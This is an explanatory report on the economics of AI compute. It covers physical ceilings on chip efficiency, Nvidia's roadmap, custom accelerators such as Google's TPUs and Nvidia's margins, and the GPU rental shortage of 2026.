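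Epoch AI wrongly gives the model's ceiling as 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar. That range is the number of operations one GPU at the speed limit would perform in three years. At $30,000 per GPU, a dollar would buy about 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. In a LessWrong discussion of *Predicting GPU Performance*, a reader asked about price, and the reply was that the team had originally wanted to forecast speed per dollar but had found price developments too hard to estimate.

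### A ceiling on energy efficiency

Ho and colleagues asked how many operations a standard digital chip could ever perform per joule. They add up two costs:

energy per FLOP = (transistor switches × energy per switch) + (wires charged × length × capacitance per metre × voltage²)

Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy per switch. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules (Landauer's limit), and a reliable transistor needs 10 to 100 times as much. Ho and colleagues chose wide ranges for the other quantities, such as 30 to 3,000 switches per 4-bit operation and 0.1 to 0.6 volts, and drew random values from them.

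The central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of a factor of five. Ho and colleagues divide this by 16 to convert it to 16-bit operations, because the circuitry for multiplying two numbers grows with the square of their length in bits. That gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, about 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹².

Nvidia says a 100-megawatt data centre can run 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2,500 watts per GPU including cooling, networking and CPUs. That works out to 1.6 × 10¹² BF16 FLOP per joule, compared with around 6 × 10¹¹ for an H100 server with cooling. Efficiency has risen about 2.5- to 2.9-fold in four years, close to the historical doubling time of 2.7 years that Ho and colleagues cite. The central estimate of the ceiling is still about 180 times higher than Rubin's efficiency. At the historical pace, chips would reach it around 2046, with a one-standard-deviation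 range of about 2040 to 2053.

Energy efficiency has a limited effect on price because electricity is a small share of the cost. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 costing $30,000 uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If Nvidia sold the chip at its production cost, which Cottier and colleagues estimated at about $5,300, electricity would be over a third of the total.

Electricity also sets a minimum price for compute, however cheap chips become. If chips reach the efficiency ceiling and run at 40 per cent utilisation, a dollar of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour pays for 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is about 2,200 times what a dollar spent on the chip alone buys in the H100 example, and price-performance growing at 40 per cent a year would take 23 years to improve that much. This minimum hardly affects a forecast for 2035, but it rules out extending the same trend to 2060.

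### What manufacturers' roadmaps reveal

Forecasters can use manufacturers' plans for the next two or three years. Nvidia publishes a roadmap because its customers have to arrange land, power and cooling well before the chips arrive. The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* (2026) describes the roadmap up to 2028. In 2027, Rubin Ultra's four dies should double Rubin's 4-bit speed from 50,000 to 100,000 trillion FLOP/s. Price-performance will therefore improve only if the Rubin Ultra package costs less than twice as much as Rubin's.

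Comparing the headline speeds of new chips requires the same care with formats as it did for older ones. Without sparsity, Rubin reaches 35,000 trillion operations per second, about 2.3 times the 15,000 trillion that The Next Platform lists for the previous generation's B300. The Next Platform's own comparison implies a 3.3-fold gain because it uses 50,000 trillion for Rubin, which Nvidia marks as a figure with sparsity.

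Feynman, Nvidia's GPU generation planned for 2028, will stack dies on top of one another, according to heise online's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM* (2026). Stacking shortens the distance data has to travel and fits more circuits into a package. However, TSMC still has to make every layer, and heat from the inner layers is harder to remove. Nvidia has not said how fast Feynman will be.

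Dates on a roadmap can slip. In July 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) reported that SemiAnalysis blamed the delay on problems with a circuit board. Nvidia replied that its roadmap was intact, but *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) points out that the reply did not address the rack.

Nvidia announced a scientific version of Rubin in November 2026, for release in 2028, but Peddie (2026), in *Nvidia Rubin HPC targets scientific simulation*, notes that its price, power and memory remain undisclosed. Price is the most serious omission because it determines whether using fewer GPUs saves money. For the main Rubin system, Nvidia projects that developers can train a large mixture-of-experts model with a quarter as many GPUs as with Blackwell. That would halve spending on GPUs if a Rubin GPU costs twice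 as much as a Blackwell GPU, but save nothing if it costs four times as much.

### Computing in other ways

Both ceilings apply only to standard digital chips. Optical, analogue, in-memory and reversible computing could get around some of the limits, but their main expected benefit is lower energy use. Since electricity is a small part of the cost today, a new technology would also have to deliver more computation per dollar of hardware, or at least not much less, to lower the price of compute substantially.

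**Optical computing** does arithmetic with light. A beam can multiply numbers as it passes through a mesh of optical components, losing very little energy. In 2025 the company Lightmatter reported a photonic processor that ran standard image and language networks at nearly the accuracy of electronic chips. It performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 80 watts, or roughly 8 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, fewer than an H100 chip performs. Much of the energy goes into converting signals between digital electronics and light, and optical components are thousands of times larger than transistors, so few fit on a chip.

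Optical links between chips are a different technology and are much closer to wide use. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) reports that they should let Nvidia connect up to 1,152 GPU packages in 2028, compared with 72 in a Rubin rack. They could lower the price of compute by raising utilisation. But according to The Next Platform, the industry's rule is to use copper where possible and optics where necessary, for economic as well as technical reasons.

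**In-memory computing** does arithmetic where a network's weights are stored, so the weights don't have to be moved. The **analogue** version stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. When the chip applies input voltages, the current through each cell is the product of voltage and conductance, and the currents add up along a shared wire. In 2023 IBM researchers demonstrated a chip that performed up to 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt. This is over four times an H100's peak with 8-bit numbers, but less than twice what Rubin achieves when the power for its whole data centre is counted.

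IBM's largest test used five analogue chips for a speech network with 45 million weights. At that density, a model with 100 billion weights would need about 11,000 chips. Denser memory would reduce that number, but analogue cells are noisy and their values drift. Converting the results back to digital form also takes energy and space. The start-up d-Matrix sells a digital version that avoids the noise, but the weights still have to fit into on-chip memory, which takes up a lot of expensive silicon.

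In **reversible computing**, circuits move charge slowly so that they can recover most of the energy stored in them. Ordinary chips turn that energy into heat each time a transistor switches. The start-up Vaire Computing built a test chip in 2025 to recover energy from an arithmetic circuit, and hopes to eventually improve efficiency 4,000-fold.

The difficulty is that the saving depends on running slowly. As a rule, a reversible circuit that takes s times as long per operation loses 1/s as much energy, but its owner needs s times as many chips for the same work:

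total cost = s × hardware cost + energy cost ÷ s

If a computation takes $30,000 of hardware and $3,000 of electricity, running the chips ten times slower raises the total cost from $33,000 to about $300,000, because the same work then needs ten times as much hardware. Slowing down saves money only once electricity costs more than the hardware. If price-performance keeps growing by 40 per cent a year and energy efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, that will take almost 30 years. Much cheaper chips or more expensive electricity would make it happen sooner.

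Sanders, who researched replacements for the transistor at Stanford, doubts that any of them will matter soon. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say laboratory candidates struggle to aim for even a twofold improvement in energy efficiency. They expect computing speed per dollar to improve 10- to 100-fold in about 15 years, or 17 to 36 per cent a year, mostly through better chip design.

### Adding a break to a forecast

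A forecaster can include a break in the trend as an event with a probability, a size and a range of dates. The event has to concern price, not a laboratory record. An example is "By the end of 2035, a new kind of hardware provides large-scale AI compute for at most one-fifth of the price of compute from the best conventional chips."

One way to estimate the probability is to multiply the chances of each step. Suppose a technology has a 30 per cent chance of beating the conventional chips of its day on a full-size model, a 40 per cent chance of then reaching mass production, and a 50 per cent chance of then giving buyers the fivefold saving. Its overall chance of success is 6 per cent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who use this method for AI as a whole, concede that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low result. Forecasters can also easily forget to count alternative technologies.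 If four technologies each had an independent 6 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 22 per cent. Rapid progress in conventional chips would hurt all four, however, so their chances are not really independent, and a forecaster might settle on 10 per cent.

The table combines that estimate with a possible slowdown in conventional chips. The probabilities and growth rates are only illustrative.

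| Scenario for 2026 to 2035 | Probability | Improvement in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance grows 30% a year | 60% | 14 times |
| Growth slows to 10% a year after five years | 30% | 6 times |
| Growth of 30% a year and a fivefold break | 10% | 69 times |

The median forecast is a 14-fold improvement, the same as it would be without the break. The mean is 17-fold, and about 40 per cent of it comes from the unlikely third scenario. If the break is equally likely to come in any year from 2031 to 2035, each year gets two percentage points, so a forecast for the end of 2033 should give the break a probability of 6 per cent.

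Splitting the estimate into steps also shows how to update it. If one of these technologies beat conventional chips on a full-size model and then reached mass production, the estimate for it would rise from 6 to 50 per cent, and the remaining doubt would be about price.

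## Who keeps the saving when companies design their own chips?

A cheaper way to produce compute lowers its price only if sellers pass the saving on. The price can also fall without technical progress, if sellers accept a smaller margin or buyers avoid paying it. Google and Amazon avoid most of Nvidia's margin on part of their computing by designing their own accelerators. The effect on the general price of compute depends on the size of that margin and whether other customers share the saving.

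### Production cost and selling price

A seller's gross margin is the share of the price that remains after production cost:

gross margin = (price − production cost) ÷ price

A chip that costs $5,000 to make and sells for $20,000 has a gross margin of 75 per cent. Not all of this is profit, because the seller still has to pay for research, software and staff.

Nvidia doesn't publish what its chips cost to make. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates the cost for one Blackwell-generation GPU. High-bandwidth memory is the largest item at $2,900, since the B200 has 192 gigabytes at around $15 per gigabyte. Joining the memory and the silicon in one package costs another $1,100.

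The two pieces of silicon that do the calculations make up less than 15 per cent of the total. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC charges $17,000 for a wafer and that 40 to 70 per cent of the pieces on it work. About 65 pieces of this size fit on a wafer, so a working pair costs roughly $900. That leaves about $1,500 for power components, the circuit board, assembly and failed packages. Epoch AI assumes that 5 to 35 per cent of packages fail, which is expensive because Nvidia can't recover the memory and silicon inside them.

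Most of these inputs are informed guesses, but only a large underestimate would change the overall picture. Jensen Huang said in 2024 that a Blackwell GPU would cost $30,000 to $40,000, although Tom's Hardware reported a later clarification that prices would vary because Nvidia wouldn't sell just the chip. Epoch AI puts the chip's gross margin at about 80 per cent, which implies a price of $32,000. The H100's margin is similar if it costs $5,300 to make and sells for $26,000. SemiAnalysis put it at over 85 per cent.

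Nvidia reported a company-wide gross margin of 74.8 per cent in the quarter to 25 October 2026. It sells most Blackwell chips as part of larger systems, which probably have lower margins and so reduce the company-wide figure. Operating expenses, including research, were only 8 per cent of revenue, so Nvidia kept about 67 cents of every dollar of revenue as operating profit.

### How much of the gap is margin?

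Epoch AI's price-performance data for the last quarter of 2025 seem to show a large advantage for custom chips. The data are scaled so that an H100 at its 2025 price equals 1.

| Chip | Performance per dollar | Price used |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.8 | What customers pay Nvidia |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.3 | What customers pay Nvidia |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.4 | What Amazon pays its partners |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.9 | What Google pays Broadcom |

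The TPU v6e scores 3.3 times as high as the GB200, but the GB200's price includes Nvidia's margin, while the TPU v6e's includes only Broadcom's. At a gross margin of 80 per cent, Nvidia's customers pay five times the production cost. If Broadcom's margin on the TPU v6e is around 60 per cent, as Epoch AI assumes, Google pays 2.5 times the production cost. Scores per dollar of production cost are then about 8.8 for the GB200 (1.76 × 5) and 14.7 for the TPU v6e (5.88 × 2.5). Without the difference in margins, which accounts for a factor of two, the TPU v6e's advantage falls from 3.3-fold to 1.7-fold.

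Some of the remaining 1.7 comes from having less memory rather than from better design. A TPU v6e has 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, less than half as much as a GB200 for each unit of peak speed. Memory is the most expensive part of a Blackwell chip, so a chip with less of it looks better on a measure that counts only arithmetic. A company that runs AI agents would need that memory. On the other hand, the GB300's score is probably too high for developers who don't use 4-bit numbers.

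The same estimates give a rough idea of who could keep the saving. A buyer would need about $13,700 worth of GB200s to match the peak speed of one TPU v6e, which costs Google about $4,100. Suppose Google sold the TPU to another company at a gross margin of 30 per cent. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* quotes this margin from Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak, who applies it to Google's sales of newer TPU systems.

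| Share of the $13,700 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Production cost | $1,650 |
| Broadcom's margin | $2,450 |
| Google's margin | $1,750 |
| Outside buyer's saving | $7,850 |

If Google uses the chip itself, it keeps the last two amounts, $9,600 in total, which must cover its design and software costs. If it raised its margin to 70 per cent, the outside buyer would save nothing compared with a GB200. The benefit to everyone else therefore depends on Google's prices, including rental prices, as well as on the chip.

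Broadcom's share is large, though most TPU users never deal with the company. TIKR, an investment site, reports that Broadcom's company-wide operating margin was 68 per cent in the quarter to July 2026, about the same as Nvidia's. That figure includes a large software business, so the operating margin on TPUs may well be lower. Amazon may have more room to bargain because it works with several partners, including Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI.

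The gap is smaller when measured by spending on whole servers. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) divided the research firm Omdia's estimates of each company's 2024 server spending by the computing capacity the company gained.

| Company | Spending on AI servers | H100-equivalents gained | Spending per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $22 billion | 1,000,000 | $22,000 |
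| Meta | $20 billion | 550,000 | $36,000 |
| Amazon | $26 billion | 700,000 | $37,000 |
| xAI | $7 billion | 200,000 | $37,000 |
| Microsoft | $32 billion | 800,000 | $39,000 |

Microsoft and xAI bought almost exclusively Nvidia chips and paid 1.7 to 1.8 times as much as Google for the same capacity. That range is probably a better guide to what Google saved in 2024 than the ratio of 3.3, because servers contain many parts that cost Google as much as anyone else and the TPU v6e began to ship only late that year. Amazon had hardly any advantage because Trainium2 made up only about 5 per cent of its server spending.

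However, the capacity figures are Dean's own estimates, and an error of a few hundred thousand chips would change the result considerably. Dean also expected the gap to nearly close in 2025, with Google paying $20,000 per H100-equivalent and the others paying $22,000 to $23,000. A cost advantage measured in one year may depend on which company has just moved to a new generation of chips.

### When does designing a chip pay?

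A company that designs a chip pays for the design once, however many chips it goes on to use:

average cost per chip = unit cost + design cost ÷ number of chips

Suppose a company can buy accelerators for $25,000 each, or spend $500 million designing its own and have them made for $15,000 each. Both chips do the same amount of work.

| Chips made | Design cost per chip | Average cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
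| 10,000 | $50,000 | $65,000 |
| 50,000 | $10,000 | $25,000 |
| 200,000 | $2,500 | $17,500 |
| 1,000,000 | $500 | $15,500 |

Each chip saves $10,000, so the company recovers its $500 million design cost at 50,000 chips. Beyond a few hundred thousand chips, that cost is small compared with the total saving.

Software raises the break-even point. Nvidia's customers can use its programming system, CUDA, and the many programs others have written for it. A company that designs its own chip has to write or adapt much of this software. If that work costs $300 million, the break-even point rises to 80,000 chips.

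The project may also fail, in which case the company has spent the $800 million and still has to buy Nvidia's chips. With a 60 per cent chance of success, the expected saving per planned chip is $6,000, and the company needs to plan for 133,000 chips to break even.

Even a custom chip that works can save less than expected. If the new software reaches 30 per cent utilisation while Nvidia's chips reach 40 per cent, each custom chip does three quarters of the work and replaces only $18,750 worth of Nvidia hardware. The saving per chip drops from $10,000 to $3,750, and the break-even point rises to about 356,000 chips. Most designs are replaced after a few years, so the company has to reach such volumes again with each generation.

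*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) describes two earlier failures of this kind. IBM, Sony and Toshiba developed the Cell processor, which found its first major use in the PlayStation 3 in 2006. The companies dropped the line three years later, partly because it was hard to program. ClearSpeed, which made highly parallel chips, shrank after three years of low sales.

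Google passed any plausible threshold long ago. According to Epoch AI, the roughly 800,000 TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had the computing power of 2 million H100s. At that pace, Broadcom ships 356,000 TPUs in about six weeks. Meta and Microsoft also have custom chips, but Epoch AI says they produce far fewer than Google and Amazon. A company that needs 20,000 accelerators would spend less on Nvidia's margin than on a team to design its own chips.

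### When users leave a general-purpose chip

A fixed saving per chip is a simplification, because the chip a company could have bought keeps improving. Thompson and Spanuth include this in a model of when users should leave general-purpose processors such as CPUs. They compare one specialised chip with the series of general-purpose chips that a user could buy for the same money. The specialised chip starts out faster and stays at that speed, while the general-purpose chips get better every year. Specialisation pays if:

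initial speed advantage ≥ (e^(rT) − 1) ÷ (rT)

Here r is the logarithm of one plus the yearly improvement in general-purpose chips, and T is the number of years over which the two options cost the same. T is long when few users share the design cost, because the specialised chip is then expensive and the same money would buy many rounds of general-purpose upgrades. Thompson and Spanuth assume a design cost of $30 million, a production cost of $50 per chip and a new general-purpose chip every four years.

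| Initial speed advantage | Chips needed at 48% yearly improvement | Chips needed at 8% yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

CPU performance per dollar improved by 48 per cent a year from 2000 to 2004 and by 8 per cent a year from 2008 to 2013. By this model, the slowdown made specialised chips worthwhile for many more uses. But the right-hand column is too optimistic, because nobody keeps a processor for as long as T. T is about 17 years for a twofold advantage and 81,000 chips, and 82 years for a hundredfold advantage and 15,000 chips. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than the volumes.

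In AI, Nvidia's GPUs now serve as the general-purpose chip. They run more kinds of program than a TPU, and their price-performance has improved by about 40 per cent a year, almost as fast as CPUs improved in their best years. At that rate, a custom chip with a twofold advantage loses it in two years, compared with nine years at 8 per cent. If the chip arrives a year late, its advantage is down to 1.4-fold.

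Shipments of custom accelerators are booming, although by this reasoning they should struggle. A likely reason for the mismatch is that Thompson and Spanuth assume the same markup on both kinds of chip. Nvidia's customers pay four or five times the production cost, so a custom chip that is no better than Nvidia's can still save its owner a lot of money. Much of the case for custom chips would therefore disappear if Nvidia cut its prices.

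The cost of rewriting software slows companies' moves both away from Nvidia and back to it. Thompson and Spanuth use a figure of $11 per line of code, or about $1 million for a program of 100,000 lines. A company that has paid this to leave Nvidia has less reason to return when Nvidia's next chip is better.

### Will competition lower market prices?

Until recently, other companies could only rent TPUs from Google, but Google now also sells them for use in customers' own data centres. SemiAnalysis reports that the AI developer Anthropic wanted at least a million, and *Broadcom to Supply 3.5GW Google TPU Compute for Anthropic Starting 2027* describes an agreement for 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, after 1 gigawatt in 2026. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* adds that Broadcom is also increasing shipments of custom chips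 for OpenAI and Meta.

Nowak expects Google's direct sales of TPU systems to reach $84 billion in 2027 and $108 billion in 2028. That would make Google a serious competitor, but Nvidia's data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in one quarter of 2026.

Competition can lower prices even for companies that stay with Nvidia. SemiAnalysis argues that buyers benefit from TPUs "even before turning one on", presumably because a credible alternative helps them negotiate. Such discounts would be hard to detect, since large buyers rarely disclose what they pay.

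Companies' own chips have had little visible effect on Nvidia's margin so far. It rose from 73.4 to 74.8 per cent in the year to October 2026, while TPU shipments were growing quickly. For the following quarter, Nvidia expects only 71 to 72 per cent, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A year earlier, Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia expected its margin to stay in the mid-70s despite rising costs.

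Higher costs explain the expected drop in Nvidia's margin better than competition does. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for the next fiscal year. If the margin falls from 74.8 to 71.5 per cent while prices stay the same, production costs have risen by 13 per cent. Nvidia would have to raise prices by 13 per cent to restore its margin, so a lower margin this quarter could be followed by higher chip prices.

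Costs may be holding back custom chips as well. MEXC, a trading platform that carries market news, gives prices of $10,500 to $15,000 for TPUs and $40,000 to $50,000 for Blackwell chips. It also cites a forecast by the bank UBS that Broadcom will ship 3.7 million TPUs in 2026. At those prices, the shipments would bring in $39 billion to $56 billion. That is close to the $60 billion Broadcom forecasts from AI, so the TPU prices are probably what Broadcom charges. The TPUs shipped in the third quarter averaged 2.5 H100-equivalents each, so the price per H100-equivalent would be $4,200 to $6,000. A TPU v6e cost Google about $4,400 per H100-equivalent, so the newer chips may be no better value.

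Nvidia has several reasons to expect its margin to hold. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026) reports that the company's finance chief, Colette Kress, said on 1 December that demand still exceeded supply. While chips are scarce, Google can sell every TPU it can get without forcing Nvidia to cut prices. Google also doesn't need to price its chips far below Nvidia's, since a moderate discount is enough to attract buyers. And Google's chips need the same kinds of memory and packaging as those of Nvidia, which raised its commitments for future supplies from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter.

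Many of Nvidia's customers also couldn't design their own chips. Its data-centre sales to smaller cloud companies, industry and other businesses grew by 195 per cent in a year, to $47.5 billion. The figures from secwatch.observer imply that sales to hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, grew by about 71 per cent. Several hyperscalers have their own chips. Custom chips may therefore be taking some of the hyperscalers' spending, but Nvidia has easily found other buyers.

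A large price cut therefore seems unlikely while the shortage lasts. If demand weakened or Google's output caught up with demand, shrinking margins could lower the price a lot, because price equals production cost divided by one minus the margin.

| Gross margin | Price of a chip that costs $6,400 to make |
|---|---|
| 80% | $32,000 |
| 75% | $25,600 |
| 60% | $16,000 |
| 50% | $12,800 |
| 30% | $9,100 |

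A fall in gross margin from 80 to 60 per cent would halve the price of the chip. The price of compute would fall by less, since chips made up only 44 per cent of hardware and energy costs in the training runs that Cottier and colleagues studied. If nothing else changed, those costs would drop by 22 per cent.

The lower margin would be a one-off gain, but it could look like faster progress. If it halved chip prices over five years while chips improved by 40 per cent a year, price-performance would grow by 61 per cent a year during that period, then by 40 per cent a year once the margin stopped falling.

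A shift towards custom chips can distort Epoch AI's average in the same way, even if no price changes. If a fifth of the money now spent on GB300s went instead to TPUs at Google's procurement cost, the measured performance per dollar of that spending would rise by about 30 per cent. Google's own costs would have fallen, but a company renting those TPUs might pay the same as before.

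## Why can compute become dearer while chips improve?

Renters sometimes pay more for the same chip even as better ones come out. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the hourly rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38 per cent, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At 40 per cent utilisation, a dollar of rent bought about 8.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in October and 6.1 × 10¹⁷ in March. Meanwhile, Nvidia was selling Blackwell chips with roughly twice the H100's performance per dollar of purchase price.

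### How a rental price forms

The number of chips in data centres hardly changes over a few weeks. Users compete for these chips, and each will pay at most what an hour of compute earns them. Suppose providers have 100 identical chips and four groups of users want them.

| Users | Chips wanted | Value of an hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI coding service | 60 | $12 |
| Video generator | 30 | $6 |
| Start-up training a model | 30 | $4 |
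| University laboratory | 50 | $2 |

The coding service and the video generator take 90 chips, and the start-up gets the last 10. The rent settles at about $4, because a higher price would leave those 10 chips idle. If the coding service then needs 80 chips, the video generator has to compete for the remaining 20 and the rent rises to $6. A 12 per cent rise in total demand has therefore raised the rent by 50 per cent.

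Rents can also fall a long way. The owner has already paid for the chip, so renting it out for anything above the running cost is better than leaving it idle. An H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws about 1,650 watts, so its electricity costs 13 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Over several years, providers can add chips. They build while rents exceed the full cost of new capacity and stop when they don't, so rents tend towards that cost:

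long-run rent = (yearly capital charge + yearly running cost) ÷ hours rented per year

According to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Jensen Huang put the cost of a gigawatt of AI infrastructure at about $50 billion in October 2026. A gigawatt supports about 480,000 GB300s by SemiAnalysis's conversion, so the infrastructure costs about $104,000 per chip. Recovering that over five years with a 12 per cent return takes about $28,900 a year, or $3.30 an hour if the chip is never idle. Electricity adds about 17 cents an hour. A reasonable long-run rent is therefore around $3.50 an hour, or $4.30 if the chip is rented only 80 per cent of the time.

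The length of the contract largely determines which of the two forces matters more. Cape Fear Advisors compared what data-centre companies earn per megawatt with the cost of building. The last column converts the figures to dollars per chip-hour, assuming every contract is for GB300s.

| Contract or cost | Per megawatt and year | Per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, three to six months | about $40 million | $9.50 |
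| IREN, three years | over $20 million | over $4.70 |
| Nvidia's contract with IREN, five years | $18.2–18.7 million | $4.33–4.45 |
| Nscale's average, five years | $13.5 million | $3.20 |
| IREN to Microsoft, five years | $9.7 million | $2.31 |
| Build cost spread over five years | $8.6–11.4 million | $2.05–2.71 |

A customer who needs chips for the next three months has to outbid everyone else who needs them now, whereas one who commits for five years can pay a provider to build new capacity, so the price stays closer to cost. But the contracts may come from different stages of the boom, and their megawatts may not be measured the same way. The five-year contracts also differ widely in price, which suggests that price depends on more than contract length.

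### Why old chips usually lose value

A renter who only cares about output will pay for an old chip in proportion to the work it does:

rent of old chip ≈ rent of new chip × (work per hour of old chip ÷ work per hour of new chip)

Nvidia's B300 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. If a B300 rents for its long-run cost of $3.50 an hour, an H100 should rent for about $1.54. If a later chip offers twice the B300's speed for the same rent, the H100's rent falls to 77 cents. Eventually the rent no longer covers the H100's electricity and data-centre space, and the owner removes it.

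H100 rental prices followed this pattern until late 2025. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts one-year contracts at $2.70 to $3.40 in the first half of 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025, a 44 per cent fall in the midpoint.

The same formula explains how an old chip can gain value. When new chips are scarce, their rent rises, and the old chip's rent rises with it. In late November 2026, a B300 rented for $10.85 an hour, which would make an H100 worth $4.78 an hour if only arithmetic speed mattered. The H100 rented for only about $2.95, probably because it has too little memory for many current models. That is still well above what it would fetch if a B300 rented for $3.50 an hour.

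SemiAnalysis found H100 customers renewing their contracts, some until 2028, at the same rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. Most observers had expected Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) to become much cheaper as Blackwell arrived.

These renewals are evidence against the investor Michael Burry's 2025 argument that large technology companies were overstating their profits by spreading the cost of their chips over too many years. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, contrasts that argument with the H100's rising rent. But Burry's claim concerns a chip's whole life, and a shortage in its fourth year is weak evidence of what it will earn in its sixth. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found that chips from before 2020 have continued to lose value, with their median advertised rent falling from $1.77 in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026.

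During a shortage, a company that bought H100s in 2023 can therefore use them profitably for longer, which lowers its cost per FLOP, while a company that rents them pays more.

### What H100s, H200s and B200s rented for in 2026

A contract price is the price a buyer and a provider agree on for a rental lasting months or years. A transaction price comes from completed rentals, many of them short. An advertised price is what a provider posts on its website, whether or not anyone pays it. The table lists them separately, in dollars per chip-hour.

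| Kind of price and date | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 | 1.70 | – | – |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | 2.35 | – | – |
| Transactions, 7 September | 3.28 | 4.56 | 6.75 |
| Transactions, 16 October | 2.74 | – | – |
| Transactions, 23 November | – | 6.53 | 9.07 |
| Implied price, 28 November | 2.95 | 6.88 | 9.52 |
| Advertised on-demand median, early November | 3.92 | 4.61 | 7.99 |

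The contract prices come from SemiAnalysis's monthly survey of more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers. Its last public range for one-year contracts was $2.10 to $2.70, in April 2026.

The September and 23 November figures come from Ornn, a trading platform for compute. 정 reports the September figures, and SpaceX资讯 (2026) reports the November ones in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. The October figure is from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and the implied prices are from its *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The apparent fall in H100 rents between September and October may partly reflect a change of index. Transaction prices are also volatile, and H100 rents ranged from the mid-$2s to above $3 in the 30 days before Ornn's September reading.

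Advertised prices were higher than transaction prices for the H100 but lower for the H200 and B200. There are several likely reasons:

- Sarı takes a median across providers, so a small provider counts as much as a giant one. EconoTimes' October index gives more weight to larger rentals.
- Providers often advertise chips they don't have. Sarı could confirm availability for only 30 per cent of H100 listings and 15 per cent of B200 listings. A low posted price for a sold-out chip says little about what a customer would have to pay.
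- Listings under one model name can include different versions of the chip, network connections and levels of service. H200s ranged from $2.09 at Beam to $13.78 at Microsoft Azure.

Posted prices also react late. According to SemiAnalysis, providers change their on-demand prices only when too many chips are idle or every chip is taken. Its composite index, which combines its survey with cloud and marketplace prices, went from $2.84 in October 2025 to $2.80 in March 2026, although on-demand chips were sold out from February. A forecaster who watched only that index would have missed the 38 per cent rise in one-year contract prices.

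Small providers can be much cheaper. Lium's median H100 price in November was $1.79, less than half the median across all providers. Rents for pre-2020 chips fell mostly at smaller clouds, although Lium's low price doesn't itself show a decline. Sarı's median for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45 in the same two years, though adding expensive Blackwell chips to the group probably caused much of that increase.

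The H200, which has more memory than the H100, rented for 1.4 times as much in early September and 2.3 times as much by late November. This suggests that users were increasingly short of memory rather than arithmetic capacity. However, the H200's price jumped 15 per cent in one week in late November, so it may be based on only a few rentals.

### What caused the shortage?

Rising demand is the best-documented cause. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $25 billion a quarter later, and that image and video generators and open-weight models were also using more compute. By March, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. SemiAnalysis helps arrange GPU rentals and sells data about them, so it isn't a neutral observer, but its account fits the prices.

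The memory shortage also made compute more expensive. In early 2026, contract prices for LPDDR5 and DDR5, two common kinds of computer memory, were heading for four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their own costs had risen. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new data-centre projects, which reduced the supply of compute.

SemiAnalysis also says that high-bandwidth memory and TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers are scarce. For accelerators, the quantity of high-bandwidth memory probably matters more than its price. The memory in a B200 costs about $2,900, so if that doubled and Nvidia passed on the increase, a $32,000 chip would cost 9 per cent more. B200 rents rose much more than that. But a memory shortage limits how many accelerators manufacturers can finish.

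Chip packaging may also have contributed to the 2026 shortage, though this is more of an inference. Every accelerator with high-bandwidth memory needs advanced packaging, and a lack of it limited Nvidia's output in 2023. However, SemiAnalysis doesn't single out packaging in its explanation of the 2026 shortage.

Evidence on power is indirect. SemiAnalysis reports sharply higher prices for gas turbines and rented data-centre space, as a shortage of electricity and buildings would produce, but these prices don't measure how many chips had to wait for a connection. Chip factories take years to build and large data centres usually take more than a year, so it's reasonable to infer that supply couldn't respond within the six months in which H100 contract prices rose by 38 per cent.

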